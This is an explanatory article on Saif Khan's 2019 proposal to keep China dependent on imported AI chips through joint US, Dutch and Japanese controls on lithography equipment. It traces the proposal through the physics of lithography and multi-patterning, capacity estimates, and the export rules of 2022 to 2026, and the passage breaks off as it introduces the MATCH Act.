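# Controlling chipmaking equipment to preserve an AI chip lead: Saif Khan's 2019 argument and its results

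## What Khan's 2019 brief argued

AI chips are computer chips designed for training or running artificial intelligence models. A few factories make the best ones, using machines sold by a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese companies. China buys both the chips and the machines. Saif M. Khan's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019) is an eight-page brief on how those three countries' governments could keep China dependent on imported chips by jointly withholding the machines. Khan, an intellectual-property lawyer with a physics background, wrote it as a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

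### Chips, machines and licences

There is no fully agreed definition of an AI chip, Hanna Dohmen of CSET told the Associated Press. Khan used the term for three kinds of chip. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are mostly used to train models. Field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure, are mostly used to run trained models. Application-specific integrated circuits are used for either job. All three handle the arithmetic of neural networks quickly and cheaply but do much else badly. In CSET's *AI Chips*, Khan and Alexander Mann estimated that the same AI work can cost tens to thousands of times more on older or general-purpose chips.

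Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design a chip with specialised software and send the design to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon discs called wafers. The fab builds the circuit in layers, repeating roughly the same cycle for each. One machine deposits a thin film of material. A lithography machine then prints the layer's pattern by shining light through a patterned plate (the photomask) onto a light-sensitive coating (the photoresist). An etching machine cuts the pattern into the film, and process-control machines measure the result and look for defects. Chipmakers label each generation of the process with a "node", such as 90 nm or 7 nm. Smaller nodes are more advanced, though on recent nodes the number no longer corresponds to any actual dimension of the chip.

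An export licence is a government's permission to ship a listed item to a particular foreign buyer. Whether listing an item stops its export depends on how officials decide licence applications. They can judge each application on its merits, or they can apply a presumption of denial and refuse unless the applicant justifies an exception.

### The argument in five steps

Khan did not number the premises, but they fall into an order:

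1. Leading AI work needs AI chips. Training a system such as AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, could cost tens of millions of dollars on AI chips and orders of magnitude more on less specialised ones.
2. No country can make leading AI chips from a purely domestic supply chain, the United States and China included. Cost and technical difficulty have thinned out the equipment makers and the advanced fabs to a few companies in a few countries.
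3. Lithography is China's primary chokepoint, meaning an input that it needs, cannot make, and can buy only from a few suppliers who could refuse. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5 nm light, cost more than $100 million each and, in Khan's view, were necessary for 5 nm chips. ASML and Nikon of Japan are the only sellers of the next best kind, immersion machines, which use 193 nm light with water between lens and wafer and served nodes from 45 nm to 7 nm. Deposition, etching and process control, where American and Japanese firms dominate, are secondary chokepoints.
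4. China is very unlikely to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. Khan's reasons were the poor allocation of resources under central planning, a shortage of skilled workers, the complexity of the machines and the advantages of incumbents.
5. So if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly withheld the equipment, Chinese fabs would eventually be able to reach the 90 nm node at best. Leading AI chips typically need 16 nm or smaller, and China would have to import them.

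Firms from three countries held more than 90 percent of the equipment market, and six companies held 78 percent. Khan listed those six and the share of revenue each drew from China.

| Company | Country | Share of world equipment market | Share of own revenue from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | 18.8% | 30% |
| ASML | Netherlands | 17.6% | 15% |
| Lam Research | United States | 16.8% | 16% |
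| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 16.7% | 18% |
| KLA-Tencor | United States | 6.4% | 16% |
| Nikon | Japan | about 2% | 28% |

The revenue figures cover whole companies, so Nikon's 28 percent includes its cameras. Market share is a poor guide to leverage here. Applied Materials has a larger share than ASML, and Nikon's is tiny, but fabs can get immersion machines only from ASML and Nikon.

The fifth step is less precise than it looks. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, already had some capacity at 14 nm in 2019, on imported machines that no new export rule would take away, so "eventually" means only after those machines wear out. The 90 nm figure is also the level that Chinese lithography machines might reach, so it applies only if China has no foreign machines for anything finer. Banning only EUV and immersion machines would not ensure that, because Chinese fabs could still buy older foreign machines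 good enough for 65 nm. In the longer follow-up, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) noted that Intel had even made its 45 nm chips without immersion, by printing some layers in more than one pass. He added that mass production strictly requires immersion or EUV only from 28 nm down.

### What the endnotes settle

In the brief's endnotes, Khan proposed controls on equipment for nodes of either 45 nm and below or 65 nm and below, and advised against extending them to 90 nm. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's lithography company, was developing a 90 nm machine. There was little evidence that the machine worked reliably or could sell at scale, but foreign export controls at 90 nm would give SMEE customers. Such controls would also achieve little, since AI chips made at 90 nm are much slower and less efficient than leading ones.

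Lithography equipment for 45 nm and below was already on the export control lists of the United States and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty states coordinate their export controls. Khan complained that officials often granted export licences for it, so he proposed a presumption of denial, which Washington was already applying to many companies on its trade blacklist, including Huawei. Unlike existing policy, his proposal called for three governments to refuse the licences together.

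If the Dutch stayed out, Khan suggested, the United States and Japan could instead control certain deposition, etching or process-control machines. This was a real but weaker fallback, for two reasons Khan gave in 2021. Many of those machines are used for several nodes, which makes it hard to set a precise threshold, and China's best prospects for making its own equipment lay outside lithography.

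Drawing on CSET's analysis and talks with experts, Khan identified know-how as China's critical bottleneck, ahead of funding, blueprints or products to take apart. He meant the implicit knowledge that engineers pick up by doing the work. He wrote that even if China attracted enough talent, it would also need massive state subsidies. The importance of know-how limits what export controls can achieve, because a ban on selling machines doesn't stop engineers from changing employers, and a country that has to build its own machines will learn by building them. Khan conceded that it was unclear how long a concerted effort would take China.

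### Dependence, not denial

Khan's stated aim was to make China dependent, in the near to middle term, on imports of American and allied chips for high-end AI. Chinese companies would go on buying these chips, and the sellers' governments could stop particular sales. This differs from a policy of denial, which would keep the chips out of China. The 2019 brief does not propose banning chip exports.

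The two policies can conflict. In 2021 Khan estimated that private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while state subsidies to China's own chip industry were about $15 billion a year. Most of that private spending supports foreign chipmakers as long as the imports continue. If the imports were cut off, Chinese buyers would have to spend the money on worse domestic chips, giving China's chipmakers the kind of guaranteed demand that subsidies struggle to create.

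The 2019 brief is heavily hedged. Khan wrote that controls "could" preserve the allied advantage and that their effects would be complex. He expected equipment makers to lose revenue, at least in the short run, including firms whose products stayed uncontrolled, because a fab without lithography has no use for etching machines. He also warned that companies might move operations to countries without controls, as happened after the United States restricted satellite exports, and that China might retaliate. His forecast about Chinese lithography is firmer in the summary than in the body. In the summary, he calls failure within the decade "very likely". In the body, he writes that "preliminary analysis" suggests China will probably stay reliant on foreign equipment for at least ten years, and that a thorough assessment "requires further research". Khan promised a fuller report on the trade-offs.

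### Where the idea of a chokepoint comes from

Khan cited two works of political science for the underlying theory. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman observed that global economic networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs because of economies of scale and the convenience of using what everyone else uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they called the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off from it, which they called the chokepoint effect. The state needs suitable domestic laws and agencies to do either. Where the hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together, as is the case with lithography.

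Farrell and Newman's detailed cases were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Chips came up mainly as an example of backlash. After the US government moved to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Farrell and Newman expected that, in general, the more a state uses its position in a network, the harder its targets will work to get out, so a government can use up a chokepoint.

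The other source, which Khan read in draft, was Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*. They asked when a good deserves the attention of a state's leaders, and answered with a product:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

The externality is a cost or benefit to the country that private firms leave out of their decisions, and nationalization is the degree to which it favours one nation over its rivals. The terms are multiplied, so an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are very important to an army, but they are not strategic because nearly any country can get them. Khan used dependency, one of the paper's three kinds of externality. A Chinese firm that buys foreign chips does not count the damage to China if the supply stops, and with few suppliers and no substitutes that damage could be large.

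Ding and Dafoe's historical example was nitrate, the raw material of explosives. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply, and a British blockade cut Germany off from it in the First World War. The blockade hurt Germany, but German chemists had found a way to make synthetic nitrogen. Ding and Dafoe noted in a footnote that Germany might have lost much earlier without it. The example gives reason to doubt that a chokepoint will last.

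They also argued that American controls on chipmaking equipment could shift Chinese sales to European and Japanese rivals. Because the industry has steep learning curves and high entry costs, companies stay ahead by selling as much as possible, so those sales could give the rivals a long-run advantage. This is a strong objection to the United States acting alone, and it is the best reason for Khan's insistence on joint controls.

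### What changed in 2021

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which CSET published in January 2021, expanded the short 2019 brief into a full programme. Khan kept EUV and immersion lithography at the centre and set out three options for controlling equipment. Governments could control lithography alone, which he called simple and precise, only the other chokepoints if the Dutch stayed out, or all of them if every necessary country took part. Controlling all of them would be more complex, but American firms would share the losses, which might help persuade the Dutch and the Japanese, and China would have to replace many kinds of machine at once instead of concentrating on lithography. He added photomasks, photoresists and the software that links a chip design to a given fab to the proposed controls. Fabs consume photoresist continually, so a ban would affect existing factories as well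 as new ones. The paper also aimed to keep advanced chip production in the United States and allied countries, a goal the 2019 brief had barely mentioned.

Khan also compared the effects of different thresholds. The second column below shows the cost of the chips China could still make, relative to 5 nm chips, then the state of the art. The last column shows the estimated gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of goods) that American, Japanese and Dutch equipment makers would lose over two years.

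| Controls apply at and below | Cost of chips China could still make | Chinese equipment market affected, 2021 | Lost gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | $0.92 billion |
| 5 nm | less than 2 times | none | minimal |

Khan called controls at 45 nm the boldest option but thought 28 nm or 16 nm more sustainable, partly because China already had substantial capacity at 40 nm. To win over companies and allies, he proposed public research funding equal to the lost margins.

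Khan softened his prediction about existing fabs, now expecting China's advanced capacity to stay flat or shrink. He considered it speculative that China's imported machines would fall into disrepair. That outcome would also require controls on technical data, since otherwise foreign engineers could keep servicing the machines. Fabs in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries could receive exemptions.

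Khan argued that governments should block chip sales to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and firms working with the military, but should broadly permit civilian sales. He warned that wide controls on chips could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. He expected China to respond with more subsidies and perhaps limits on rare earths or gallium, but thought drastic retaliation was unlikely.

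The forecast for lithography hardly changed. Khan reported CSET's estimate that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines and might never succeed, though he allowed that "a surprise is possible". By then, SMEE was planning an immersion machine for 28 nm, which he expected to process wafers at less than a third of the speed of the leading models.

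## Why lithography limits chipmaking, and how older machines stretch the limit

Khan argues that lithography is the main chokepoint because the wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how fine a pattern it can print. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Most of those machines add or remove material, and the lithography machine determines where. Chipmakers can get below the wavelength limit by printing one layer's pattern in several passes, which is how Chinese fabs make AI chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

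### One exposure

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of the photomask's pattern onto a small patch of the wafer, then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes. The light changes the photoresist's chemistry, so that a developing liquid washes away either the lit or the unlit parts and exposes the film beneath for etching. For every later layer, the machine has to line up the new image with the earlier pattern to within a few nanometres.

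Fine lines on a mask spread the light sideways, and finer lines spread it wider. The optics have to catch some of that spread light to rebuild the lines on the wafer. If they miss it, the photoresist receives an even blur. Shorter wavelengths spread less and wider optics catch more, which leads to a formula that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

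The pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, so the half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. Numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the photoresist and the angle of the illumination. Engineers work to lower k1, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit. The table assumes 0.3, a plausible value for production, and shows the limit beside it.

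| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.3 | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry deep-ultraviolet | 193 nm | 0.93 | 62 nm | 52 nm |
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |

Immersion machines use the same light as dry ones, but they put water between the lens and the wafer. This raises the limit on numerical aperture from 1 in air to about 1.44. In practice, immersion achieves a resolution slightly finer than 43 nm. An anonymous chip-industry veteran, writing as Lithos Graphien in *Litho World & Commerce* in 2023, put the lowest usable k1 at 0.27, which gives a resolution of 38 nm.

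EUV machines get their advantage from light with a wavelength 14 times shorter than that used in the most advanced older machines. Almost every material absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. A laser makes the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that if one of the mirrors were as big as the Earth, its worst flaw would be under two centimetres high. He considers EUV machines the most complex that anyone has put into serial production.

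These half-pitches don't correspond to node names, which on recent nodes are only labels. At the 7 nm node, the finest metal wires have a half-pitch of about 18 nm, and neighbouring transistor gates sit 54 nm apart. An EUV machine can print those wires in one exposure. An immersion machine, at 38 nm, is too coarse by a factor of about two, though the node name would suggest a factor of more than five.

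### Printing finer lines than the light allows

Chipmakers ran into the immersion limit long before anyone proposed using it against China. ITRS's *Lithography* (2011), a chapter of the industry's joint technology roadmap, put the limit for single exposures at a half-pitch of 40 nm. Factories were already using double patterning to make 32 nm memory chips.

Suppose a layer needs lines at a 40 nm pitch, but the machine can't print a pitch below 80 nm. The direct solution is to split the pattern between two masks. The fab prints every other line and etches them into a hard film under the photoresist. It then coats the wafer again, prints the missing lines in the gaps, and etches the combined pattern into the layer below. This method is vulnerable to misalignment. If the second image lands 3 nm too far left, the gap to the left of each new line is 3 nm too narrow and the gap to the right is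 3 nm too wide.

The alternative gets the extra lines from a single exposure:

1. Print and etch temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. Deposit a thin film over everything, so that it coats the sides of the lines as well as the tops.
3. Etch straight down until the film survives only on the sides.
4. Remove the temporary lines. Each one leaves behind two thin walls, and the walls have a pitch of 40 nm.
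5. For quadruple patterning, use the walls as new temporary lines and repeat steps 2 to 4. The pitch falls to 20 nm.

The thickness of the film sets the width of the walls, so the light no longer limits it. A pitch of 20 nm is a half-pitch of 10 nm, slightly finer than EUV manages in one exposure at a k1 of 0.3. But the method produces only long parallel lines, and a circuit needs lines that start and stop. The fab has to use more masks to cut the lines, and each cut has to land in the right place.

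Double patterning improves immersion's resolution from 38 nm to 19 nm, which is not quite fine enough for the 7 nm node's tightest wires, so some layers need more passes. Graphien reported that the first 7 nm chips were made on immersion machines because EUV was not ready, and that 7 nm chips took three or four passes for a handful of critical layers, the most anyone had attempted with immersion. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0* (2015) listed eightfold patterning with 193 nm light as a possible route below an 11 nm half-pitch. The obstacle to printing smaller features with immersion machines is therefore cost rather than a hard optical limit, and EUV users face that obstacle too. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), from the successor to the ITRS roadmap, concluded that EUV would not replace multi-patterning and that chipmakers would probably use the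 two together.

### What the extra passes cost

Each additional pass uses machine time that could go to another wafer and adds another chance of ruining chips. If each exposure and its etch left 99.5 percent of the chips unharmed (a hypothetical figure), 67 percent would survive 80 passes and 55 percent would survive 120.

Alignment errors are harder to manage. Fabs normally let a wafer run through any machine in a matched set, so that production continues when one machine stops. According to Graphien, this nearly doubles the alignment error compared with using the same machine each time. A fab that needs more accuracy can print a wafer's critical layers on one machine, run that machine more slowly and measure more often. It can also check each image before etching and, if the image is misaligned, strip the photoresist and print again. All of this uses up capacity. A fab that reprints 30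 percent of its images needs about 30 percent more machines.

In *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Fedasiuk and Torres estimated that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, does with EUV. They also repeated a trade-press projection that SMIC's 5 nm process would cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with a yield as low as 20 percent.

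Multi-patterning also moves work from lithography to other equipment. Making one set of lines by the five steps above takes one main exposure, two depositions and about six rounds of etching or stripping. Khan warned in an endnote that EUV might have the reverse effect, reducing the need for etching and process-control machines and so reducing American firms' sales. A country without EUV needs more and better machines of these kinds. McGuire doubted that China could make 5 nm chips without both EUV and advanced American etching and deposition equipment.

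Khan's fallback, if the Dutch did not take part, was to control the secondary chokepoints. These controls should therefore hurt a fab that lacks EUV more than one that has it, but they are still awkward to enforce because many of the machines are also used for older nodes. Graphien pointed out that self-aligned methods also reduce the need for the tight alignment on which regulators had based their thresholds.

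### How many chips the machines could make

A rough calculation shows how much a fleet of immersion machines could produce despite these costs:

good chips a year = machines × wafer passes an hour × working hours ÷ immersion passes per wafer × chips per wafer × yield

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 90 | Chinese purchases in 2024, as estimated by Fedasiuk and Torres |
| Wafer passes an hour | 275 | Low end of the range in Fedasiuk and Torres |
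| Working hours a year | 6,000 | Assumption: 68 percent of the year, leaving time for repairs, measurement and reprinting |
| Immersion passes per wafer | 40, 80 or 120 | Assumptions, explained below |
| Chips per wafer | 60 | Assumption: chips of the largest size that fits in one exposure |
| Yield | 20% or 50% | The low 5 nm figure above, and a more comfortable assumption |

Fedasiuk and Torres counted more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip, with a dozen or so critical layers that need two to four passes each. A wafer needs about 40 passes through immersion machines if only the critical layers use them, and 80 if every step does. The second figure rises to nearly 120 if the count of 80 leaves out the repeat passes. On chip size, IRDS gives dimensions that imply a full exposure field of 26 by 33 mm. A 300 mm wafer has the area of 82 such fields, but only about 60 fit whole inside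 the round edge.

With these inputs, 90 machines would make 148.5 million passes a year. At 80 passes per wafer, that is enough for 1.86 million wafers, which would produce 22 million good chips at a 20 percent yield.

| Immersion passes per wafer | Good chips at 20% yield | Good chips at 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 million | 111 million |
| 80 | 22 million | 56 million |
| 120 | 15 million | 37 million |

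The AEI estimate is close to this. Fedasiuk and Torres assumed that each machine runs every hour of the year and makes 2.4 million passes, and they concluded that the 90 machines could support "several million" wafers. The table implies 1.2 million to 3.7 million. They compared their wafer estimate with the 800,000 AI accelerators that Huawei reportedly planned to ship in 2025, but a wafer holds dozens of chips, so the real margin is far wider than this comparison suggests. They also judged that China's whole fleet of several hundred machines could almost certainly print Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million chips. Even on the table's worst assumptions, ten machines could print that many.

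The inputs are uncertain, because AEI's report takes the machine speed from a 2015 ASML press release and the step count from a 2016 trade article, neither of which describes a Chinese fab. Even a fivefold error, though, would not change the conclusion that something other than the number of immersion machines limits Huawei's output. IAPS expected China's production of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1 to 2 percent of the amount American companies produce. Many of the machines presumably print ordinary chips, and Fedasiuk and Torres named memory and packaging as bottlenecks alongside the making of processors. A ban on new immersion machines would therefore take a long time to reduce the supply of AI chips. It would have an effect sooner if China tried to make up for weaker chips by producing many more of them.

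### Testing the 90 nm ceiling

Khan's 90 nm figure has held up well for a fab that contains only Chinese equipment. McGuire gave the same figure in November 2025 and noted that the node dates from 2004. China's existing fabs also use imported machines, so they would be limited to 90 nm only if a ban covered EUV, immersion and the secondary equipment, and the imported machines wore out.

A ban on EUV alone is far from enough to hold back China's chipmaking. Graphien recalled that the American officials who pressed the Dutch for a ban in 2019 believed that only EUV could make 7 nm chips in volume, so a ban should have held China at 10 nm. No EUV machine has gone to China since 2019, according to AEI's *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*. But Dean Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told Congress that every chip from companies like Huawei was made on ASML's immersion machines.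 Without EUV, a fab pays more for each chip and gets fewer good ones, and both problems get worse at each new node.

Adding immersion machines to the ban still leaves out dry machines. These reach 62 nm in one exposure and, in theory, 31 nm with double patterning, which is finer than a single immersion exposure. China has many of them, and ASML sold most of its dry machines there in both 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*.

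Whether installed machines wear out as assumed depends mainly on who services them. Servicing covers calibration, consumables, software updates and repairs, and TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* (2026) doubted that outside firms could fully replace the makers' precision parts and proprietary software. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reported that immersion machines need ASML's attention about every six months. That figure comes from a single unnamed expert, and Fedasiuk and Torres cite CNAS for it, so they don't add independent support. CNAS expected a cut-off to degrade China's fleet significantly within a year, whereas continued servicing might keep machines running for up to 30 years. McGuire thought that China probably could not keep the machines running at all without ASML.

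McGuire, CNAS's authors, and Fedasiuk and Torres all want governments to stop the servicing, but this has not been tested directly. The closest case involves other equipment. American firms stopped maintaining machines at advanced Chinese fabs after Washington restricted the work in 2022. By McGuire's account, SMIC's most advanced fab kept running and even expanded, though Dutch and Japanese suppliers were still helping it. Graphien's evidence on lithography is mixed. Immersion machines can run for months without intervention and are available more than 97 percent of the time, but when one breaks down badly, ASML's engineers arrive within hours.

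Cutting off servicing would probably hurt the most advanced chips first. A machine that has drifted by a few nanometres can still print a coarse layer in one exposure, but it can't do multi-patterning at 7 nm. But the capacity calculation suggests that Huawei's target needs only a small part of the fleet, so Chinese fabs could stockpile parts, strip some machines to repair others and save the best ones for AI chips. That would delay the decline, perhaps by years, though it would not replace ASML's software or calibration. Van Gerven (2026) reported in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* that the Dutch government still allowed servicing as of April 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that a bill pending in Washington in October would bar ASML from both selling and servicing chip machines in China.

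Upgrades can make an old machine perform better than it did when it arrived. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* explains that ASML is allowed to maintain machines in China but not to improve their performance beyond narrow limits. The limits matter because better alignment makes further passes practical. A machine's accuracy also depends partly on software. Graphien expected ASML to meet new export rules by shipping the same hardware with reduced alignment performance, which a later change of settings could restore.

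Access to foreign subcomponents affects the other half of Khan's assumption, that China's own machines are limited to 90 nm. These parts include vacuum pumps, power generators, optics, and the stages that move the wafer, and equipment makers can often choose between competing suppliers. McGuire reported that Chinese equipment makers were still buying them from allied countries, chiefly Japan, after the US government cut off most American supplies. Ball added that American and allied firms could legally sell China even some components of EUV machines. Chinese equipment makers could use such parts to improve their machines past 90 nm while the ban on complete machines remained in force, and without them might struggle to supply even a 90 nm fab.

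## How the proposal relates to the export controls of 2019 to 2026

The block on selling EUV machines to China predates Khan's brief. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship one to a Chinese customer, widely reported to be SMIC. According to a January 2020 Reuters report, American officials first looked for a way to stop the sale themselves. US export law covered a foreign-made machine bound for China only if controlled American parts made up more than a quarter of its value, and ASML's machine fell below that threshold. The officials therefore lobbied the Dutch government. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, officials there gave him an intelligence report on what China might gain from the technology. The Dutch government then let ASML's licence lapse.

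Newspapers reported the hold-up in November 2019, before Khan published in December, so he could not have prompted it. His paper added an argument for treating immersion machines the same way, under a standing policy of three governments.

### Influence and resemblance

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress set up in 2018, recommended that policy in its final report in March 2021. It wanted the State and Commerce Departments to align American licensing with that of the Netherlands and Japan, so that all three countries would apply a presumption of denial to EUV and immersion lithography machines bound for China. The Commission expected China to struggle to make chips at 16 nm and below as its fabs lost the means to repair or replace their equipment. Khan had proposed the same licensing policy for the same countries and machines, and had also assumed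 that imported machines wear out. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was one of the fifteen commissioners.

Matheny moved to the White House the same month. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, was already running technology policy at the National Security Council. Khan joined the Council's staff during Joe Biden's presidency (January 2021 to January 2025) and later advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department writes the export rules.

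So the people who had argued for equipment controls were in a position to act on the idea. That makes some influence likely, especially on details such as which machines to control and which governments to recruit. But the controls might have been the same without the brief. American officials were already lobbying the Dutch government before Khan published, and by 2022 they had new reasons to go further, including a July report by the analysis firm TechInsights that SMIC had made a 7 nm chip. Records of officials' internal deliberations could settle the question, but most are not public.

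Khan returned to the argument twice before entering government, in a 2020 Brookings Institution paper with Carrick Flynn and in the longer CSET programme of 2021. Both times he still aimed to make China dependent on imported chips, but the Biden administration chose a different aim.

### The October 2022 rule beside the brief

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued the rule that is still the core of American policy. The rule overlaps with Khan's brief less than people commonly assume.

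| | Khan's 2019 brief | US rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Machines able to serve nodes of 45 nm (or 65 nm) and below | Chinese fabs making processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, or advanced memory |
| Equipment | EUV and immersion lithography, with other machines as a fallback | Almost any American item bound for such a fab, plus a new listing for some deposition machines |
| Licensing | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs, case by case for foreign-owned ones |
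| People | Know-how named as China's bottleneck | Americans need a licence to support such a fab |
| Countries | United States, Netherlands and Japan together | United States alone |
| AI chips | Sales continue | Presumption of denial for the most powerful chips |

Besides using different numbers, the Commerce Department based its main threshold on what the buyer makes, while Khan based his on what a machine can do. Under his proposal, a machine that crossed the threshold would be off limits to every Chinese buyer. Under the Commerce Department's rule, an American firm could sell an etching machine to a Chinese fab making 28 nm chips but be refused a licence to sell the same machine to a fab making 14 nm chips. In practice, the rule was close to the 16 nm option in Khan's 2021 paper.

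A ban on machines would not have included the restriction on people. It covered servicing as well as sales, and applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, wherever they were, but not to a Dutch engineer working for ASML. The restriction took effect within five days, and American suppliers pulled their engineers out of the affected fabs.

On tactics, the United States departed most sharply from the brief by acting alone. No American company makes lithography machines, so the rule relied on Khan's fallback of restricting deposition, etching and process control equipment. American firms also risked losing Chinese customers to Dutch and Japanese rivals, a danger Ding and Dafoe had described. American officials accepted that risk, hoping the allies would follow.

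The largest change, though, was the ban on selling China processors that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data transfer between chips, which included Nvidia's A100 and H100. Three weeks before the rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that the United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep as large a lead as possible. Selling China good chips works against that aim, whereas Khan's proposal was intended to allow it.

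The controls have never completely cut China off from American AI chips. Nvidia designed a version of the A100 with slower data transfer and sold it in China until the Commerce Department extended the controls to cover it in October 2023. The Trump administration later loosened the controls in part. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended chip sales by arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is roughly Khan's reasoning, and the administration later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China by early December 2026.

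### Bringing in the Dutch and the Japanese

Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023 but published no text. Each government then wrote rules under its own law, and the rules differed.

| In force | Government | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 categories of equipment, 11 of them for deposition and 4 for lithography |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's more accurate immersion machines, some deposition equipment |
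| November 2023 | United States | Somewhat less accurate immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese fabs |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Licences for those same immersion machines |
| December 2024 | United States | 24 more types of equipment, about 140 more companies on the trade blacklist |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection equipment |

Japan's rules do not mention China, but they require an individual licence for exports to any destination outside a list of 42 friendly countries and regions, which does not include China. The Dutch rules also apply whoever the buyer is, but at first they covered only some immersion machines. A machine needed a licence if its overlay, the error in lining up one layer with another, was 1.5 nm or less. Older models such as ASML's NXT:1980i did not need one, which left a serious gap because Chinese fabs could use them to make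 7 nm chips. ASML could also keep delivering some of the newly restricted machines under existing licences until the end of 2023.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed part of the gap by extending American controls to immersion machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm if they were going to an advanced Chinese fab. To get around the problem that had stopped officials in 2019, it cut the share of American content needed for the controls to apply to these machines from a quarter to zero, so a single controlled American part was enough. The Dutch government objected to other countries licensing Dutch machines, and in September 2024 it began requiring its own licences for the same models. The American requirement then no longer applied, because the United States had exempted countries with an equivalent control.

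In this episode, the U.S. government claimed authority over an ally's exports, and the ally regained that authority by adopting the control itself. The legislation now before Congress would take the same approach on a larger scale.

In December 2024 the Commerce Department went further by using the foreign direct product rule. The ordinary test for whether US law covers a foreign-made machine counts its American parts. Under this rule, the machine can also be covered if its maker used American technology or software, or a factory whose key equipment derives from them. The department also applied the rule to machines that contain a chip made that way, as nearly all modern equipment does. On paper this gave Washington authority over most of the world's chipmaking machines. But the department exempted exports from a list of allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, so the rule mainly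 covered equipment from places such as Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan.

### Where the coalition leaks

The exemption preserved a difference in how the three countries control sales. An American firm needs a licence to sell almost anything, including spare parts, to an advanced Chinese fab, and will probably not get one. A Dutch or Japanese firm mainly has to check whether the item is on its government's list. If it isn't, the firm can usually sell it to the same fab and send engineers to service it. The Dutch and Japanese governments also did not announce a presumption of denial for listed items. Both said they would judge applications case by case, the practice Khan had complained about in 2019.

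American controls have the opposite weakness. They depend on who the buyer is, so Chinese companies have reason to obscure it. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in 2024 that a wafer-carrying bridge connected a restricted SMIC building to an unrestricted one. A fab can also order machines for 28 nm production and later put them to other uses. Countrywide controls avoid this problem because they cover every Chinese buyer, but they also make suppliers lose sales to ordinary fabs, so governments have limited them to short lists of machines.

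Neither a countrywide ban on a few machines nor a ban on sales to named fabs is enough alone. The first lets an advanced fab buy every other machine, and the second still allows sales to a neighboring fab that isn't named. Khan's 2019 proposal was countrywide, so it would have covered the neighboring fab too, but it would not have stopped Japanese firms from selling parts to Chinese equipment makers.

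### The MATCH Act

A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would combine the two approaches and push allies to adopt both. Its sponsors are Representative Michael Baumgartner (H.R. 8170) and Senator Pete Ricketts (S. 4281), both Republicans, according to With Honor's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer also backs it.

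The draft prepared for introduction, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out a timetable:

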